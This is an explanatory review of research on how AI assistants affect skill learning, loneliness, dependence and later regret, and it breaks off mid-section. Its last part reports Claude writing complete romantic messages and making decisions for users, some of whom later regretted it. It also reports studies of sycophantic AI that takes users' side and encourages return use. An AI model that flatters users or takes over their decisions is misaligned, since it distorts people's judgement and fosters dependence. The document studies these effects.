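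The experiments did not test either explanation. Some of the AI group may instead have simply been annoyed at losing something useful, whereas the control group lost only a list of solutions they had already seen. The test also came straight after the help ended, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### Answers and explanations

At the end of the second experiment, the people who had the AI reported how they had used it. Their results on the last three problems differed a good deal:

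| Use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Because the participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The bottom two rows suggest how much that choice could matter. The people in both rows did every problem alone, yet those who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, against 77% in the control group. Apart from chance, only differences between the people themselves can explain this gap. At 12 percentage points, it is as large as the gap between the control group and the people who took answers. All four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, but three easy problems are a rough measure of ability.

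To separate the effects of different kinds of AI help from differences between the people who use them, an experimenter has to assign the help. Bastani and colleagues did this with high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), and Yao summarizes the results in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Students who practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on the practice problems but 17% lower grades on exams without AI. Other students used a tutor version that gave hints, which also raised practice grades but without the loss on the exams. Practice grades alone would therefore not have revealed the harm from the standard version.

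Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the experiment closest to the programmer's case. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to do it.

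The AI group did not gain much in return. They took about 23 minutes and the others took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also used the screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. Four people had the AI write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking the AI to check or fix their code, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%.

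Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood what it had written scored 86%. A sample of two proves very little, and again nobody told them how to use the AI. But their requests for code looked much like those of the people who scored 39%, and the two groups differed in what they asked next.

Such a comparison is difficult to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which require users to write fewer questions, to reduce learning further.

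*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In the experiment, 210 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the computer labs were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI, those students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. A week later, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations.

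This was standard ChatGPT, without built-in hints or safeguards, but 44% of the students with access used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16% used it to draft text. In the terms of the worked example, asking for an explanation had a negative later cost (a benefit), at least for this task. Contractor and Reyes warn that students may use AI differently on other coursework, where they want to save time, and that the overall effect on their learning could still be bad.

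### Trials in real classes

Two trials in real classes, one over eight weeks and one over three semesters, found that AI helped students learn. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, or to carry on as usual. *Teaching with Gemini* covers 1,763 students across both groups. The researchers asked teachers in the Guided Learning classes to use it in half of each week's lessons for eight weeks, and scores in those classes were 0.26 standard deviations higher than in the others. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because typical progress there is slow.

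*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports learning gains from a trial with 7,200 students in 55 science, engineering and mathematics classes. Instructors designed their own uses of AI and could refine them as students responded. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term.

In Sierra Leone and in the 19 universities, a teacher decided what the AI was used for, which may explain some of the benefit. But both trials compared classes that used AI with classes that carried on without it, so they can't separate the teacher's contribution from the AI's.

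### Never learning a skill and losing one

None of Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew Trio before the experiment, so the results are about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. There is much less evidence that people lose an ability they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly in doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors detect polyps. They counted only the examinations that doctors did without the system, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the system arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

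A fall of six percentage points is serious for patients, though the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study had no control group, so the fall may have had other causes. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors began to choose whom to examine with the AI. Detection may also vary with the season, or it may have been falling already.

In a randomised trial, patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool later did better on a task without AI than those who had not. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google employees gave the tool to two-thirds of 133 lawyers for three months. At the end, 91 of the lawyers corrected a draft full of errors without AI, and outside attorneys graded the corrections without knowing who had used the tool. Those who had used it did 0.32 standard deviations better on average, according to The Signal's *Human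 Advancement* (2026).

Nearly all of the gain went to lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who did 0.45 standard deviations better. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that both strong and weak scores became more common among them. Autor takes this to mean that people need a foundation of expertise before AI help makes them better. He may be right, but the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026) points out that the junior result rests on 24 people, only seven of whom had worked without the tool. Google also conducted and paid for the trial, according to Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026).

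The endoscopists and the senior lawyers were all experienced, so experience alone doesn't seem to determine whether AI help strengthens or weakens a skill. Perhaps it matters that the lawyers had to judge and edit what the tool wrote, while the endoscopists could leave some of the looking to the system. Call-centre workers may also have learned from their AI assistant. Yao cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found that when the assistant went down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, though they had also been in the job longer by then.

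Losing a skill is easier to notice than failing to learn one. An endoscopist can compare this month's detection rate with last year's. But a junior programmer who can't write a date function now couldn't write one in her first month either, so she would see little change. She would need to compare herself with the programmer she would have become without the AI, which she can't do. An experiment with a control group can only estimate the difference.

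In the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most developers said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research, and trial and error. Several thought the effort of finding an answer used to be part of how they learned.

### Following people for longer

The fraction experiments took about 15 minutes per person and the trial with patent lawyers took three months, both shorter than the programmer's year. Short experiments can show that a kind of help changes what people learn, but not whether the effect builds up, levels off or disappears once people notice it and adjust.

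Yao's study, last revised in November 2026, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from how people practised, expecting those who got help from an AI to solve more problems at the first attempt and make fewer quick attempts to fix errors.

After ChatGPT came out, users who fitted this pattern more closely tended to improve less. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was weaker, and could be due to chance, among users who also appeared on the rosters of two major competitions that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these competitions, a contest for university teams, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores.

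Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who had used AI to practise better and kept out people who had used it to avoid practising. But a programmer who is simply getting better also solves more problems at the first attempt and would do well in the contest, so the study can't show that AI caused either the slower improvement or the higher scores.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale but show only how people use the abilities they have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

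AI researchers have also paid the question little attention. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. To test the programmer's case directly, researchers could randomly assign new developers to different kinds of AI help for a year, test them without it every few months, and test them again some time after the help ended.

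### When a lost skill is no loss

Before satellite navigation, sailors found their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then doing calculations with a clock and printed tables. A sailor with GPS reads her position off a screen. If she forgets how to use a sextant, she has lost a skill, but on a summer weekend along the coast she is no worse off, and may well be better off, since she can spend the time she saves learning about tides.

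Losing the skill could matter on an ocean crossing, where she might need to find her position without GPS. Lightning can destroy the boat's electronics, and somebody may jam the signal near a conflict. A spare receiver in a metal box protects against lightning but not jamming. So whether losing the skill is harmless depends partly on how likely the tool is to fail and what backups she has.

It also depends on whether she needs the skill to tell when the tool is wrong. Near the coast she doesn't, because if the screen shows her in deep water and she can see rocks ahead, she knows there is a mistake without using a sextant. In the middle of an ocean there are no landmarks, and the sextant may be her only independent check.

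The same two considerations apply to AI. Yao writes that routine skill loss looks benign if AI is always available and reliable, but that where AI makes errors, people need expertise to catch them. The endoscopists' lower detection rate matters to patients in every examination done without the system, but it would matter much less if the system were always running and made up the difference.

Programmers can probably do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of functions to become less important, but people still need to read code and find errors in order to supervise an AI. Yet their AI group fell furthest behind on finding errors. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported breaking problems into parts less when they used AI, but it is unclear whether people need that skill to direct an AI well. A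 programmer can check some code just by running it, for example to see whether a date function returns the right day, but she still has to think of testing leap years.

A skill can also matter because people need it to learn something else. Grace Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which any calculator can handle. A child who never understands fractions will have trouble with algebra, even if a calculator is always available.

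None of this takes account of what the person wants. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American, hopes that people who know about deskilling will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. A weekend sailor might keep practicing with her sextant because she enjoys it. The programmer wanted to be able to work without AI, so she would have lost something she cared about even if every future client allowed AI and the code was always correct.

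## Does repeated use lead to isolation, dependence and compulsive use?

The programmer in the invented case lost practice by asking an AI for her code. She may also have lost some conversations, since she would otherwise have asked coworkers many of those questions. In the closest experimental test of this, regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than users who gave them up for a day, though few of them had been using AI for company. In a much larger experiment, people who held personal conversations with AI for a month became lonelier. The evidence on dependence and compulsive use is weaker because most of it is self-reported.

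### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether anyone was messaging ChatGPT from another device. Participants who lasted the full period received a bonus of $80 for the two weeks or $5.71 for the day.

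In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dolan (2026) explains that the researchers gave the control group a day off from ChatGPT because it made the purpose of the study harder to guess, and because they hoped it would keep dropout similar in the two groups.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. So the break deprived few people of a companion. If their social lives changed, it was more likely because they had lost a source of recipes, drafts and answers.

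Loneliness fell more in the group on the long break (β = −0.10). Two weeks after people went back to using AI, the gap looked larger (β = −0.16). Here β is the effect in standard deviations, so −0.10 is a tenth of the typical spread between people before the experiment. The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the break had no effect, and researchers usually attribute differences with values above 0.05 to chance.

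| Outcome | Effect (β) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

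Chance could explain the average difference in time spent socialising, but it does not easily explain why the difference grew steadily over the two weeks. The extra socialising did not appear to take time away from work.

At the end, the people on the long break described in their own words how their social lives had changed. In about 42% of the answers, they reported little or no change, and in about as many they reported an improvement. In 19%, they said they had looked for more contact with others. In 7.7%, they said they had gone to a friend, relative or colleague for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or help with ideas for work. Others mentioned spending less time on their devices or paying more attention when they talked to people.

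The recipes are the most interesting part for understanding how reasonable requests add up. People don't usually ask a colleague about a spreadsheet to feel less lonely, but they get a conversation along with the answer. Someone who gets a better answer from an AI in ten seconds has no reason to notice that the conversation is missing. But 7.7% is a small share, about 20 people if everyone on the long break who finished the study answered the question.

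Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell more after stopping among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, as one would expect if the habit of not asking people builds up slowly. The number of minutes a day they spent with AI made no difference, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI replaces contact with people. Minutes may be a bad measure, though, since asking a colleague a question takes much longer than asking a chatbot the same question.

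### How far to trust a small effect

An effect of 0.10 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness, a change she might well not notice. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.30 or more, and estimates that are barely statistically significant tend to be somewhat too large. They also departed from their preregistered analysis, although the original method gave similar results.

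The participants reported their own loneliness and contacts, and they knew how long their break was, so the results may reflect *expectancy*, the tendency to report what one expects to feel. By the ninth day without ChatGPT, a participant who is repeatedly asked how many people she has talked to can probably guess what the researchers are looking for. However, neither mood nor general well-being improved, which counts against this explanation, because someone who believed in the benefits of a break from AI would presumably have reported feeling better overall.

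In the two-week group, 86% of participants finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group, probably because the two-week group was offered $80 and the one-day group $5.71. If the people who left the control group had busier social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and again got similar estimates, but they could only adjust for what they knew about the people who left.

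The sample also leaves out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, including people whose jobs depend on it and people who could not bear to go two weeks without it. The most dependent users may therefore be missing from the study.

The loneliness result two weeks later is a little puzzling. If having no AI to ask made people less lonely, the benefit should have faded once they could use AI again. They may have kept up some of the contacts they had made. They also reported using AI less than the control group, but activity logs shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups.

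### Talking to AI for company

People who talk to a chatbot because they are lonely seem to feel less lonely at first. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments, which Knowledge at Wharton describes in *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* After one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, people felt less lonely, about as much as they did after talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but showed no empathy had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. The researchers found the benefit again when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week.

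In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned 296 students in their first term to one of three daily activities. Some texted another first-year student they had never met, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and chatting with Sam worked no better than writing in the journal.

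Yet students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The two trials may therefore agree more than they seem to. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation. Li and colleagues used a questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship, and two weeks of chatting with Sam didn't change the answers. Each chat can be worth having for the relief it brings without making the person any less lonely.

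Li suggests that the students missed the chance to give something back. They were more likely to return another student's kindness than Sam's. Those with a human partner were also the most likely to continue after the trial ended, so there was little sign that the others had become dependent on the chatbot. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful, and that chatbots may help isolated people, such as some elderly adults, more than students surrounded by other students. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

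A larger experiment did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked about half of 12,365 French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The rest carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. They ate dinner alone more often and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family. They also rated the conversations as enjoyable.

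With 296 students, Li and colleagues could easily have missed a harm that shows up among 12,000 people. The comparison groups also differed. The French control group did nothing special, so the harm might come from dwelling on personal matters every day, with or without an AI. Fréget suggests that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. A diary might do the same, and the French experiment can't rule that out. The British Columbia trial included a journal group for this reason, although writing one sentence a day leaves little room for brooding.

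Unlike the programmer who made the requests in the log, the French participants talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to. Some of them had presumably never wanted to, and a person who confides in an AI as a daily chore may get less from it than one who turns to it on a bad night. The experiment shows the effect of more of these conversations on people in general, which may differ from the effect on those who choose to have them.

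### What heavy users have in common

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

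The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between these groups. For example, people with a voice chatbot seemed slightly less lonely than people who typed, as long as they didn't use it much. The revised version by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It still reports that people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on measures of emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that does harm.

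Most people scored far below the top of these scales. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use over the four weeks was about five minutes a day, though one person averaged nearly 28 minutes.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

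In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical. OpenAI was also studying its own product. Even so, the concentration matters when reading the trials' averages, because an average close to zero could include large effects on a few people.

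### Why cause may run both ways

Suppose a man's marriage ends in January. He is lonely, so he starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings, and by June he does it for two hours a night. Researchers who surveyed him in June would find a heavy user who is lonely, but he was lonely before he opened the app. He might also have called his sister on some of those evenings if he hadn't been using the chatbot. The researchers couldn't tell from the survey how much of his loneliness in June came from the divorce and how much from the calls he didn't make.

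Fang and colleagues' findings about heavy users have the same problem. They assigned people to voices and topics but let them decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences.

Following the same people for a year helps somewhat, because it shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company became lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt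 less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Something else could also have caused both changes, such as a move to a new city that led first to more chatting and then to more loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about 12 months. Those who kept using it heavily for companionship and self-disclosure had lower well-being, and seeing other people less in person statistically accounted for most of the link. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for practical requests. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and a bad year might lead a user both to see friends less and to rely more on the app.

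If loneliness leads to use and use leads to loneliness, it is tempting to conclude that people will spiral downwards. They need not. Let one extra point of loneliness lead to *a* extra points of use, and one extra point of use lead to *b* extra points of loneliness. A shock that adds 1 point of loneliness then adds *ab* more by way of the chatbot, then (*ab*)² more, and so on. As long as *ab* is less than 1, the total is

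1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*).

With both *a* and *b* at 0.3, the loop turns 1 point into about 1.1, which hardly matters. With both at 0.8, it turns 1 point into about 2.8. The loneliness grows without limit only when *ab* reaches 1. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured *a* and *b* for the same people. But they show how a loop could be real and nearly harmless for most users while making a few people, for whom both *a* and *b* are high, much lonelier.

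Random assignment avoids the problem because the groups then differ only by chance in everything except AI use. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people, who became a little less lonely. When Fréget and colleagues added it, people became lonelier. Together with the year-long surveys, these results make it fairly likely that AI use contributes to loneliness. How much it contributes over years for people who choose to use it is unknown.

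### How people describe becoming dependent

Few people who call themselves dependent on AI seem to use it as a companion. In a questionnaire by Milton and colleagues, 74 young adults called themselves dependent, and only five of them reported companion uses, such as talking to favourite characters. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, whereas the other respondents used them several times a week. The length of a single sitting did not differ significantly between the groups.

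Their written answers describe a gradual build-up. People begin by handing over dull or repetitive tasks to save time. Then the chatbot becomes the first thing they think of when they have a question, whether about a restaurant, a skincare routine or a decision at work. One respondent could no longer start a project without brainstorming with AI. At some point people hand over the thinking too, and students gave the clearest examples. One knew the answers wouldn't help later and used the chatbot to "just get it over with". Others were getting better grades this way, which gave them a reason to continue.

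The student who wanted to get it over with understood the later downside and asked the AI anyway. A respondent also turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing that it would probably be better to do the work alone. Both could be cases of present bias.

Many respondents felt that their abilities were declining. One of the 74, a programmer, used to write all the code and now mostly reviews what the AI has written. The programmer had noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy, and described pressure to work faster, so that spending hours on a problem unaided no longer seemed worthwhile. Others wondered whether they had ever had the skills they thought they had. One sometimes felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing that they could learn new things without one.

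That last person may have lost no skill. Milton and colleagues collected people's reports of feeling that their skills had atrophied but did not test their abilities, so the answers can't show how often the feeling is accurate. The experiments on learning suggest it sometimes is. But a person can also lose confidence and keep the skill, like the office worker who won't send an email until a chatbot has checked it.

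The numbers may also be circular. Respondents counted frequent use as part of what dependence means, so it is not very surprising that people who call themselves dependent report frequent use. This doesn't show that frequent use made them dependent. The answers were short and written, with no interviewer to ask what someone meant, and they date from the summer of 2025.

Still, the finding about frequency is relevant to laws in some US states that require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. A person who asks twenty short questions a day would never see the warning. Milton and colleagues suggest that how often people turn to AI may deserve more attention, though they don't think their results are enough to justify changing the law.

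Dependence and loneliness appear together in a few of the answers. One respondent used AI for support when nobody was available or to avoid bothering people, and another turned to chatbots rather than people they knew. Not wanting to bother people is a considerate reason for each request, but a friend who never hears from the person may not see it that way.

The 74 found AI more exciting than the other respondents did and were keener to have it in their daily lives and jobs. When asked whether they could bear to lose access to it, they typically gave the answer furthest from dependence. Most of them did not use the word to mean that they were desperate to stop.

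### Separating habit from a lack of self-control

Researchers can't tell from the amount of use whether it is compulsive, because a heavy user may not want to cut down. To find out how much use people would rather do without, researchers have to give them a way to cut down.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022). Their 2020 experiment involved roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. One part offered people a temporary bonus for cutting their use, and the other let them set limits on their future screen time.

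The bonus tests for *habit*, meaning that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Suppose a woman who spends two hours a day on social media cuts this to one hour while she is being paid to. When the bonus ends, she has the same phone and friends as before. If she goes straight back to two hours, her earlier use was not making her want to use it more. If she settles at an hour and a half, she had been spending two hours partly because she had done so the day before. In the experiment, the effect of the bonus persisted after it ended, so social media use was habit-forming.

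A habit isn't necessarily a problem. A man who runs every morning finds it easier because he ran the day before, and he doesn't want to stop.

The limits are a test for self-control problems, because a limit is worth setting only for someone who expects to use her phone more tomorrow than she now wants to. A woman who is content with two hours has no reason to set a limit, and neither does a woman who would prefer one hour and can put the phone down. Some people may try a limit out of curiosity, but they would have little reason to let it bind them. Allcott and colleagues found that when people could set limits, their use fell substantially.

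They then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The model predicts that the same people would use social media 31% less if they had no such problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on it, that would be about 37 minutes less. Nobody could identify which 37 minutes to cut, just as the programmer can't identify which request she should have left out.

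The experiment also suggested that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Both make voluntary limits less effective, because people who overestimate their future self-control set loose limits or none, and those who ignore habit don't see that a visit today makes another tomorrow more likely.

None of the studies of AI assistants described here has repeated this design. Zhao and colleagues come closest to the first part, since they paid people to stop and then looked at their use after the payment ended. The reports and the logs differ on whether use stayed lower, so the study doesn't establish how much AI use is habit. It also didn't offer anyone a voluntary limit. There is therefore no AI figure comparable to the 31%. Applying the 31% to AI would be a mistake, because much of what people do with AI is work they would otherwise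 have to get done another way, which is rarely true of social media.

A version for AI would have to limit certain kinds of use rather than minutes, because a request for finished code takes seconds and may replace an afternoon of practice. The student who keeps deleting his chatbot app might want to block conversations after midnight but still be able to look up a train. If researchers offered such limits to a random half of a large group of users, they could see who accepted them and how much use fell.

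The student would probably accept the offer. The programmer would probably have declined it on any day before her week at the client's office, because she didn't want to ask for less code and didn't know how asking was affecting her. Limits can reveal use that people already want to be rid of. Finding little of it among AI users would be good news about compulsion, but people like the programmer would be among those who declined.

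## Do people approve at the time and regret it later, and which verdict counts?

On almost any day of her year, the programmer would have refused a limit on her requests and given the assistant a good rating, but at the end of the year she regretted the cumulative effect. Records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, include faster reversals, in which someone asks for a message to send to a partner, gladly accepts it, sends it, and comes back upset. Other people in the records seem to have come to more harm and regretted nothing, which makes regret an awkward measure of whether requests were worth making.

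### Scripts, decisions and permission

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her health, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

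They looked for three kinds:

- *reality distortion potential*, when the AI could give the user false beliefs or strengthen them
- *value judgement distortion potential*, when the user hands moral judgements to the AI
- *action distortion potential*, when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values

A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding. A larger one then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For actions, a user who asks whether to send a message now but keeps the decision is a mild case, and one who outsources many decisions in several areas of life is a severe case. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

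An assistant that confirms a false belief has served its user badly, so most reality distortion is not a case of faithful service. The other two kinds of distortion include many cases where Claude did what people wanted, as they asked. In the conversations with action distortion potential, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script for something personal. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis and an instruction to wait three or four hours before sending the next message. They sent the text with little or no change and came back to ask how to answer the reply.

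Other users let Claude decide about a job, a treatment or a relationship, and accepted the answer with a word like "perfect". A few consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Some of these users kept coming back compulsively, even though they had said they meant to act on their own. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that Claude was doing what these users asked, not pushing them in any direction.

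Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates, to which the last row adds signs that a user could not manage without the AI:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

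Handing over actions is the rarest of the three kinds at the severe level and the most common at the moderate level. Few people let an AI run their lives, but many regularly let it make some significant decisions. Rates also vary widely by subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

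### Ratings before and after regret

Users can give a Claude conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to about 564,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall, and for every kind of potential, the share was higher among conversations where it was moderate or severe.

Timing may explain some of the difference. Overall, thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76% at the start of the period to about 84% at the end, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same months. A set of conversations drawn disproportionately from late 2025 would therefore have a higher approval rate than the whole-period average even if disempowerment potential had no effect on ratings. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. But if people disliked having decisions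 made for them, the ratings for these conversations ought to be lower than average, and they are not.

Users who had acted on Claude's words and then regretted it gave ratings well below average. These ratings can't show how often people who act on such answers come to regret them, because the group was selected partly for voiced regret. Sharma and colleagues counted an action as actually rather than potentially distorted only if the user took it because of Claude and also voiced regret or said it went against her own judgement. People who voice regret about a conversation will tend to rate it badly. The group excludes someone who sent Claude's message and got a delighted reply, and someone who regretted sending it but never told Claude.

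Some people do approve at the time and regret it later. In the main sample, roughly 270 of 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) met the definition. Many of these users had sent messages to partners, former partners or relatives. Typical complaints were that "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their intuition. The definition also covers people who regret using the AI at all, such as someone who keeps returning though she knows she shouldn't.

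People seem more inclined to return to an assistant that agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. Those whose AI took their side rated its answers 9% higher than those whose AI told them they were in the wrong, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They were also less willing to resolve the conflict. Participants stated these intentions right after one exchange, so the results don't show how many would have returned.

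### Would training discourage such answers?

Approval at the time matters beyond the conversation because developers train assistants on it. A *preference model* predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use its score as a reward during training. If it gave lower scores to answers that take over a person's decisions, training would make such answers rarer.

To find out, Sharma and colleagues had Claude invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Another Claude model wrote 32 answers to each. They then used *best-of-N sampling*, which means drawing N of the answers and keeping the one the preference model scores highest. The larger N is, the more the preference model's scores influence which answer is kept.

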